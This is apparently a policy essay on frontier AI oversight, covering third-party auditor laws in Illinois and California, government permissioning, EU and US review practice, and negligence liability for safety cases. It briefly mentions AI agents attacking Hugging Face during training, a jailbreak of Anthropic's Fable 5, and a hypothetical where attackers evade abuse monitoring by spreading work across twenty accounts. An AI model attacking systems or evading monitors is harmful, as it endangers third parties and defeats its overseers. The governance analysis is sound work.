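In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor, and California began to set up a form of licence for auditors, though developers there don't have to hire one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must hire a third-party auditor every year if their revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York contain no such requirement.

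The auditor may see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

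Illinois doesn't license these auditors. Before the bill passed, one critic told a committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then clarified who may do the work, and the final Act requires "demonstrated competence", including access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without national standards.

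That objection seems overstated. The Act requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that addresses ten topics, and the auditor mostly checks whether the developer has followed it. One topic is how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The auditor must check that the developer carried out this review as its framework describes, but doesn't have to check whether the developer reached the right conclusion.

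One possible exception is that the section the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checked this thoroughly would have to ask whether the developer had reasonable grounds for its published claims about a model, which comes close to reviewing its safety argument. It's unclear whether auditors will interpret their job this broadly, and the developers who hire them will have little reason to encourage it.

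### California: a licence without a duty to use it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's laws on 9 September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect the industry to grade its own homework. However, neither law requires developers to submit their work to an outside reviewer.

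SB 813 creates the licence for private reviewers. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and specify the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider whether the applicant is independent of the companies it assesses, although those companies may pay it market rates. Grounds for suspension may include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The law expressly does not require developers to use these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

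Earlier versions were much closer to the full proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which the attorney general would designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models and withdraw certificates if needed. If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a later version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law. The legislature dropped all of this. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards is merely relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

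AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors: anyone who assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. The bill's text, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing systems they helped design. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit, and may not examine work for which they had material responsibility at that company in the previous 12 months. Audit reports must disclose material gaps in the evidence and access the auditors had. Registration screens applicants only lightly, because they mainly supply information about their services, qualifications and methods.

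An AB 1405 auditor also checks adherence, reporting on controls and on whether the company has followed its internal safety standards. SB 813 instead selects reviewers for their skill in assessing risk. They could judge a safety argument, but the law doesn't require them to or set a public goal to judge it against. The developer decides whether to ask for a review and what it should cover.

California may go further by placing independent verification organisations inside frontier companies. Newsom raised this possibility in an order on 18 September, which also brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Working inside the companies would give the organisations much better access, but requiring developers to let them in would probably take another law.

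### Reviewers who compete for the companies they judge

Scholl thinks the arrangement fails because the developer chooses its reviewer. A strict reviewer takes more of its clients' time and money, and they can leave for a more lenient one. Reviewers will therefore do the minimum the government accepts and compete on speed and price.

His best evidence is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. The agencies were certified by the government, as licensed AI reviewers would be, but that did little to prevent inflated ratings. Any penalty for an inflated rating would come years later and never threaten the agency's survival, while turning the business away would lose it market share immediately.

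The parallel is close, but AI reviewers may be in a worse position in one respect. Scholl observes that the buyer of a building usually wants a strict fire code, because a fire would destroy the buyer's own property. Some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with an undemanding reviewer, because that developer can spend more effort on features and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

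Supporters of licensing can cite the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as evidence that a reviewer can lose everything over a bad review. Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron failed. But the danger did not make Andersen careful. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, income that was more certain than any future disgrace.

Governments have also become reluctant to let an accounting firm collapse because they fear too few would remain. Scholl notes that the accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of only $745,000. A government with three licensed AI reviewers would surely hesitate to close one that reviews half the industry.

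Boeing is a weaker precedent for Scholl's objection, because no reviewers were competing for its business. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the company's aircraft on its behalf. The 737 MAX went through this process with flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Because Boeing employed the delegated reviewers, the case is stronger evidence against review inside the company than against review by licensed outsiders.

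The US aviation regulator didn't properly understand the Boeing software it was approving, partly because it had delegated so much of the assessment and partly because Boeing had kept information from it. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the regulator to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. An agency that licenses AI reviewers but does no technical work of its own could similarly be unable to tell whether those reviewers are any good.

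These cases are famous because the reviewers failed, so they don't show how often reviewers fail. Ball is probably right that most audited accounts deserve the trust they get. But a financial system can survive an occasional failure like Enron, while even one bad review of a sufficiently dangerous model might be unacceptable.

### Changing who picks and who pays

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result of the review. This bars developers from paying more for a pass, but neither state's rules on auditors' fees remove a reviewer's incentive to pass a developer to keep its business. Suppose a reviewer charges a developer a flat $1 million a year. It earns the same this year whether it passes or fails the developer, but if a failing report sends the client to a rival, the reviewer loses $4 million in fees over the next four years.

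Requiring developers to change reviewers every few years would reduce reviewers' incentive to please them. A reviewer in its final year would have no renewal to protect, and would know that a successor was about to go through its work. But the developer would still choose the successor, and a firm that hoped to be hired again later would still have reason to please the developer. Rotation also loses the reviewer's knowledge of the company. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor at AAL-3 to stay for several years, which a short rotation would prevent. Since Enron, American law has required accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads an audit, but has not required companies to change firms. This loses less knowledge, but leaves the firm with the same interest in keeping the client.

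A more direct remedy is for a public body to assign the reviewer, so that developers can't shop around. Scholl mentions that people discussed random assignment for the rating agencies, but he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make AI reviewers improve. A pure lottery would do that, but the public body could preserve competition by giving more work to reviewers who find faults that others missed. Reviewers would then compete to impress that body rather than the developers. The harder problem may be the shortage of competent firms, since a random draw could send biologists to judge a safety case about cyberattacks.

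Assignment works best with pooled fees, where developers pay into a common fund that pays the reviewers. Pooling alone does little, because if developers choose their reviewers, a reviewer paid from the fund still wants to be chosen. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the company at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they would accept disclosed terms, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and auditors with a range of clients.

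Good evidence from pollution control supports combining these remedies. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits, and the plants responded by polluting less. Because the experiment made all these changes at once, it can't show how much each remedy contributed. A second team could also check the auditors' work by measuring emissions from the same chimney, an advantage that AI reviewers lack.

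Someone would have to do the job of that second team for AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. Illinois does not license reviewers, so it has no licence to revoke. California's agency will be able to suspend an independent verification organisation, but SB 813 requires only annual reports from these organisations, not routine inspections of them.

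An inspector could take a sample of finished reviews, rerun some of the evaluations and look for claims that the reviewer had accepted without good evidence. This would catch careless reviewers long before a catastrophe exposed them, which partly answers Scholl's point that penalties arrive too late. It would be much worse at catching a careful reviewer who had accepted a plausible but wrong argument. The inspectors would also need the same scarce skills as the reviewers, so a government that hired enough of them could review the safety cases for the most dangerous models itself.

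## The case for a public regulator that can refuse permission

A government that reviews safety cases itself can also take the power to refuse them. Under this arrangement, known as permissioning, a developer may not start or continue an activity unless a public regulator has accepted its case. The developer can't switch to a more lenient regulator or overrule a refusal.

The main argument for permissioning is that the developer keeps the profit from a release while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion, with a one in a thousand chance of helping someone to kill 100,000 people. Nearly all the people who might die have no say in the release. Even an honest and competent company may accept more risk on those terms than the public would. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that drug companies don't judge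 their own risks either, since they run clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In her view, a government review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

### Four degrees of involvement

A regulator can be involved in a safety case without having the power to refuse it. There are roughly four degrees of involvement:

- The regulator receives the case. It can learn from what it reads, but the developer goes ahead regardless.
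- The regulator questions the case. It may run its own tests and tell the developer what is wrong, but it can't stop the developer.
- The regulator may object within a fixed time. If it misses the deadline, the developer may proceed. American drug trials work like this: a company may start 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the FDA puts the trial on hold.
- The regulator must approve. The developer waits for an answer, however long it takes.

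The difference between giving a regulator a fixed time to object and requiring its approval is clearest when the regulator is overloaded. Suppose three developers submit safety cases in the same month, and the regulator has enough staff to assess only one before the planned release dates. If it has a fixed time to object, the developers can release the other two models unexamined. If it must approve each release, those two releases must wait, even if both models are safe.

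In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluation would be mandatory before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release. About a week after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to block or reverse deployments.

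Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could begin by only receiving safety cases. Its staff would get practice reading them, and it could add stronger powers if there were evidence that future models pose serious risks. This plan is sensible if dangerous models are some years away, but weaker if they have already arrived, because the regulator would be practising on the cases it most needs to get right.

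### How permission works for British reactors and oil platforms

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear reactor in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The operator writes the safety case, and others in the company check it. ONR's specialists then assess it, usually by sampling the parts that matter most to safety.

The licence also lets ONR set hold points, stages the operator may not pass without ONR's consent. These can include pouring the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, bringing fuel to the site and starting the reactor. A running reactor has to shut down periodically for inspection, and the operator normally needs consent to restart it.

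The need for a regulator's permission kept a reactor at the Hunterston B nuclear power station in Scotland shut for more than two years. In 2018 the operator, EDF, found more cracks in the reactor's graphite core than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed off while EDF argued that it could run safely with more cracks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted the new case in August 2020, but only for about six months of operation.

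The operator of a new offshore production platform must submit a safety case at least six months before it plans to start operating, and may not start until the regulator accepts the case. The regulator learns about the design even earlier, when changes are cheaper. Operators must also appoint independent verifiers to check safety-critical equipment. These are private checkers chosen by the company, much as the first two positions recommend, but a public body decides whether the platform may start operating.

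The regulated industries pay for most of this work. ONR recovers nearly all its costs from the nuclear industry, and the offshore regulator charges operators for the time it spends on assessment. These fees don't create the conflict of interest found in private auditing, because operators can't switch to another regulator.

Evidence that permissioning made these industries safer is limited. No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988, but such disasters were rare before then too. After Piper Alpha, the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and operators changed their equipment and procedures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the safety cases. Hunterston B is evidence that a regulator can keep a valuable plant shut when the argument for running it is inadequate, but it doesn't show that the reactor would have had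 an accident if it had been running.

The difference in pace is also awkward. A few months of assessment are a small part of the life of a reactor design, which can last for decades, but a frontier model may have a successor within months.

### Safety cases compared with specific rules

A regulator that can refuse permission still needs grounds for refusing. It could write specific rules, such as a list of tests and a maximum score on each, or let developers choose their methods and argue in a safety case that they have done enough. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches.

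Specific rules are easier to enforce. If a rule requires a model to score below 20% on a given biology test, a regulator can check the result quickly, outsiders can see whether it did so fairly, and the developer knows whether it has complied. But experts may later find that models scoring 15% can still help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer would have followed the rule and had no incentive to do more.

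With a safety case, the developer would have to explain why a score of 15% means the model is safe enough. It could also use a better test without waiting for anyone to amend the rule. But the regulator would have to judge each case individually. Its decisions would be less consistent, and outsiders would find them harder to check because the safety case may be long, technical and partly secret.

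Buhl and colleagues leave some comparisons open. Rules can contain loopholes, while a poor safety case can slip past a reviewer who finds it persuasive. Rules take more work to write and keep current, but each safety case takes more work to review. They list six conditions that favour safety cases, and all six seem to hold to some degree in 2026:

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases | Does it hold in 2026? |
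|---|---|---|
| Experts can't specify which actions make a system safe | Rules could require the wrong precautions | Yes |
| Rules are slow to change | Old rules would lock in poor practice | Mostly, though codes and guidance change faster than statutes |
| Developers know much more than the regulator | Developers are better placed to choose precautions | Yes |
| The activity carries high risk | The risk justifies a higher cost to developers | More clearly than in 2024, at least for cyberattacks |
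| The requirement covers few developers | The regulator can review each case promptly and thoroughly | Yes, within the United States |
| Developers can absorb the cost | The cost is less likely to be prohibitive | Yes |

On the first condition, Khan finds no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's capability for cyber or biological attack. Buhl and colleagues called high risk only possible, but the case for it has since grown stronger. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, and OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web counts four companies, and possibly a fifth, that Anthropic's proposed rules would cover.

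The third condition is the weak point. Buhl and colleagues are right that a company with most of the knowledge should do most of the work. But the regulator must still notice when the company's argument is bad, and the lack of knowledge that prevents the regulator from writing good rules will also make bad arguments harder to notice.

The six conditions also don't settle whether the regulator should be able to refuse permission, because a court could instead use a safety case after an accident to decide whether the developer had been negligent. The argument for refusal is that some harm would be too large to repair afterwards. This argument is much stronger for a few very dangerous models than for frontier models in general.

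### Europe reviews without prior approval

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Most of the leading American companies have signed the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to show compliance.

Under the Code, a developer sends a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer must describe the model, explain how it identified and reduced the risks, justify its decision to go ahead, and state what would make that justification stop holding, which makes the report close to a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices, including model reporting, align with the Code and with Californian law.

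The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The developer can release the model without the AI Office accepting the report, so the Commission's role before release is mainly to receive the case.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Signatories may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. If they found nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. This second exception is understandable while competent evaluators are scarce, but it means that a model can go on sale in Europe without any outside test. When evaluators do take part, the developer picks them, and they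 don't have to judge the whole report.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also require a developer, under threat of a fine, to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does not seem to have publicly used these powers against a frontier model. If the Commission acted on a worrying report, it could stop a dangerous model quickly, but the model might already have been on sale for weeks.

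### The United States vets models without a licensing law

The American government went further than Europe in the summer of 2026, though it had much less law to act under. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

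The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days and that the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

Ten days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5 was on general release, while a limited group had access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

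According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

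The government let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases future ones. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

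Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want the process to become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported.

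The administration lifted the limits in early July, after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officially, OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it had just seen the government take a rival's product off the market, so it can't have felt entirely free to refuse. In practice, GPT-5.6 went through something close to permissioning. In September, the White House Accord moved federal policy back towards checks that the companies run themselves.

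Britain has run safety case regimes for decades but has no statute on frontier AI. The government that took office in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models but has not passed them. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it had no legal power to block the model's release, whatever it found.

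### Approval without published criteria

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours private audits, argued that the June order had really created a licensing system. He objected in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody knew how to get a licence. He thought even the officials didn't know, so they would refuse every general release until somebody produced a standard.

He was too pessimistic about the refusals, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had reached the general public by early July. But the government cleared them without publishing a standard that would explain why. A developer approved this way can't tell which of its precautions persuaded the officials, or what its next model will need.

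The argument over Fable 5 shows why a published objective matters. Anthropic had claimed that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but that a universal one (which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities) would be very expensive to find, and that monitoring would catch attackers quickly. If the government's published objective had been that no one should have a universal jailbreak, the narrow jailbreak at issue would not have defeated Anthropic's case. If the objective had been no jailbreaks at all, Anthropic's case would have failed, along with every other developer's. The government had stated no objective, so neither side could show that it was right.

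Ball's objection is a good one against what happened in June, but permissioning doesn't have to work that way. ONR and the offshore regulator publish the principles they use to assess safety cases. An AI regulator could do the same, saying what a cyber safety case must establish and how strong the evidence should be, while keeping the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Buhl and colleagues would also have the regulator explain individual decisions or be audited itself. The regulator would still have some discretion, because reducing its judgement of arguments to a checklist would lose the advantages of safety cases.

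Better measures would also help. After the ban, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If a regulator adopted such a scale after public consultation, it could publish the level at which it would refuse a release. It shouldn't accept the companies' scale without scrutiny, since they would have an interest in where the levels are set.

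### Delay

Ball also worries about delay. A developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait takes up a sixth of it. He adds that developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use their models, and that defenders and ordinary businesses gain nothing from a model they can't get.

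The regulator can shorten the wait by reading the safety argument and agreeing on the tests during training, so that it only has to check the final results before release. It can also approve a model in stages, allowing release first to firms that protect important networks, though a hundred vetted firms won't attack the safeguards as inventively as users across the internet would.

The delays so far have not been ruinous. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 had a restricted release for about two weeks. OpenAI later paused some of its own training for a similar period. The American episodes are not a fair sample, though, because senior officials gave each model their personal attention. An ordinary agency with a queue would probably be slower, and one that had to approve every minor update would be slower still. The regulator should therefore require approval only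 when a model gains a dangerous capability or loses an important safeguard.

A fixed deadline for objections would also limit delay, but models could be released before anyone has finished examining them. That risk is reasonable for a modest improvement on an existing model. If a model might be able to attack well-defended targets by itself, the company should have to wait until the examination is finished.

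### Capture

A regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates. Safety cases may make this easier, since a subjective review leaves more room for favours and the regulator depends on the developer for information. Specific rules can also invite lobbying, but companies then have to win the argument in public while the regulator writes the rules, rather than in a private discussion about one model.

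The government's relationship with AI developers is already close. Hatheway notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government and works through voluntary agreements. She also reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which leaves a regulator with few experts to hire who have never worked for the companies. OpenAI's experts in Washington were probably useful during the review of GPT-5.6, but a regulator that can only understand a model with its developer's help will find it hard to refuse permission.

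Large companies might also welcome a process that keeps smaller competitors out. When Anthropic called for a government power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Khan similarly suggests that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint could make it more expensive for start-ups to enter the frontier.

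High thresholds address much of the complaint that regulation would burden start-ups, because a small company would not have to submit anything until it had grown large. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

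The thresholds don't make the regulator any less close to the few companies left. Khan would require the regulator to give public notice, take comments and state its reasons when it changes a binding rule. That would expose some favours, but it wouldn't help much if officials believed whatever a persuasive developer told them. Such a regulator might be worse than none, because people would trust its approval. But the usual alternative is for the developer to approve its own model.

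### Political control

The most serious objection after June 2026 is that politicians could use the power of refusal for their own ends. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

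None of this proves that the ban was a punishment, and the government said it feared misuse by hostile actors. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a government that could switch off its main product at any time had great influence over it. The next administration could use the same influence to demand a different political slant from a model. Ball fears that restricted releases would also concentrate the best AI in the government and already powerful companies.

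The public now has less evidence for judging such decisions than it did before. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says officials reportedly told CAISI, days after the June order, to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISI had published its findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, outsiders could at least have checked whether the government treated the two companies alike.

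Supporters reply that refusing to create a legal power didn't prevent the government from using an informal one. A statute could set limits that the export order lacked. Anthropic proposes several that legislators could combine:

- The agency would have to persuade a court before it could fine a company or block a model. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
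- The agency could act only on listed grounds. These include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, too little access or time for the evaluation, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
- The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court process.

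Restricting the agency to listed grounds would make political abuse much harder, but it would also weaken the agency. If a qualified evaluator with enough time and access concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have no ground to act even if its own biologists found an error in the reasoning. ONR, by contrast, can refuse consent because its own specialists are not satisfied. An AI regulator with that power would need protection from ministers, such as fixed terms for its leaders, and courts would need the power to overturn its decisions. A government might still use export controls against a model that the regulator had approved, so the statute would have to say when it may do so.

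### Regulating the company

A regulator could also focus on the company as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to large developers based on characteristics of the company, rather than on whether one of its models crosses a technical threshold. It suggests that the law could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

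Their main reason is that the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a less reliable guide to how dangerous it is. California's failed 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under such a rule, a developer could train a model slightly below the threshold, connect it to powerful tools, and run it for a long time with a lot of computing power. The resulting system might be much more dangerous than a model above the threshold that only answers questions, but the rule would cover only the model above the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would also start to cover ordinary models.

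A company-wide regime would cover both systems. It could also deal with dangers not tied to any one model, such as sabotage of the company's safety systems by an employee or theft of its research secrets. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, because OpenAI's worst incidents involved agents it was training and testing, and depended on how the company ran its systems as much as on the models.

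The spending threshold also leaves a gap, because a small company might cheaply copy a leading model's abilities, or remove the safeguards from a model someone else published, without spending enough for the law to apply. A well-run company can still build a dangerous model. OpenAI's processes were good enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a regulator that had approved those processes would have known nothing about Astra itself.

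Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the requirements should be and accept that some could concern particular models, so their proposal is compatible with permissioning. British nuclear licensing already works similarly. The licence binds the company, which must keep enough competent staff to run the site safely, and ONR can still require separate consent before the riskiest steps. For AI, a company's spending could determine whether it needs a licence, and each model's capabilities could determine which steps need consent.

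## The case for acting after the fact, through courts and disclosure law

A regulator that can refuse a safety case needs some idea of what an adequate one contains, and nobody has a settled answer yet. Supporters of the fourth position conclude that the state should leave decisions about training and release to developers, require them to disclose how they assess and limit severe risks, and hold them to account in court when their conduct falls short.

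A regulator reviewing a safety case before release has to anticipate every way a disaster could happen, whereas a court examines one event, using logs, emails and sworn testimony, and decides whether the company behaved reasonably given what it knew. Other developers learn a little more from each ruling about what counts as reasonable behaviour, so the standard develops from real failures.

Ordinary law also covers everyone, including small firms below any spending or computing threshold. Developers can release safe models without waiting for approval. To stop a company, a government has to file its allegations in public and prove them to a judge, which it did not have to do before restricting Fable 5.

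The obvious cost is that courts usually act after somebody has been hurt.

### How a safety case would figure in a negligence claim

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. Courts have had little or no chance to apply this test to a frontier safety case, so any example must be hypothetical.

A developer releases a model that is good at finding software flaws. Its safety case relies on monitoring to catch criminals quickly, but records one test in which the monitoring missed attackers who spread their work over twenty accounts. A fix would have cost $2 million, and the developer released the model without it. A criminal gang then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers for three days, and the hospital sues.

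The developer might first deny that it owed the hospital a duty, since the hospital was never its customer and the gang did the damage. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crimes. But California generally requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others, and foreseeability is a major factor when courts consider exceptions. If the developer's safety case discusses criminals attacking hospitals, it will be very hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

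To decide breach, American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If such an attack had a 5% chance of happening and would cause a $100 million loss, the expected loss was $5 million and the developer should have spent $2 million on the fix. At 1%, the expected loss was $1 million and the developer was entitled to skip the fix. The parties would therefore argue mostly about the probability in the safety case and whether the developer had good grounds for it at the time.

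The developer could add that its rivals' monitoring was no better. This would help, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held that two tugs were unseaworthy without working radios, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. The ruling is useful for AI because it means a court doesn't have to wait for the industry to agree on a standard for safety cases. However, it also leaves a developer unable to be sure beforehand that it has done enough.

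Causation depends on how the gang got through. If it used twenty accounts, the developer's test is strong evidence that the fix would have stopped it. If it used one account and an employee ignored the alarm raised by the monitoring, the missing fix made no difference. The hospital would have to sue over the ignored alarm instead, and the safety case might not cover that.

The hospital can show damage fairly easily, especially if patients were hurt. Others might recover nothing. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses lost customers, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not sue in negligence for purely financial losses. Negligence law also generally doesn't compensate people for being exposed to a risk if no harm results. A developer could release a model on a seriously deficient safety case, endanger a million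 people and owe them nothing if none of them were harmed.

### The same document can help either side

In the hospital's lawsuit, both sides would probably quote the safety case:

| What the safety case records | How the developer would use it | How the hospital would use it |
|---|---|---|
| The test with twenty accounts | It searched for weaknesses | It knew about this weakness before release |
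| A 1% chance of attack | It weighed the risk and found the fix too expensive | It picked a convenient number, if its evidence pointed higher |
| A dissenting reviewer who estimated 5% | It invited criticism and considered it | Somebody warned it and it went ahead |
| A plan to repeat the tests after each update | It prepared for change | It broke its own plan, if it has no record of the tests |

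The document helps a developer that found the weakness, took it seriously and had defensible reasons for its decision, but it leaves one that found the weakness and did nothing much worse off. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, partly because Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger and the repairs would have been cheap.

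### What California and New York make developers publish

Lawsuits work better if outsiders can find out what a developer promised and what it knew. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American disclosure law for frontier AI. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, judge whether safeguards are adequate, protect unreleased models from theft and manage risks from internal use.
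- With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and the part that outside evaluators played.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the public doesn't see. They must also report serious incidents to that office.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has closely followed California's law since it was amended in 2026. It adds a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator and sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created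 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban and relies on disclosure.

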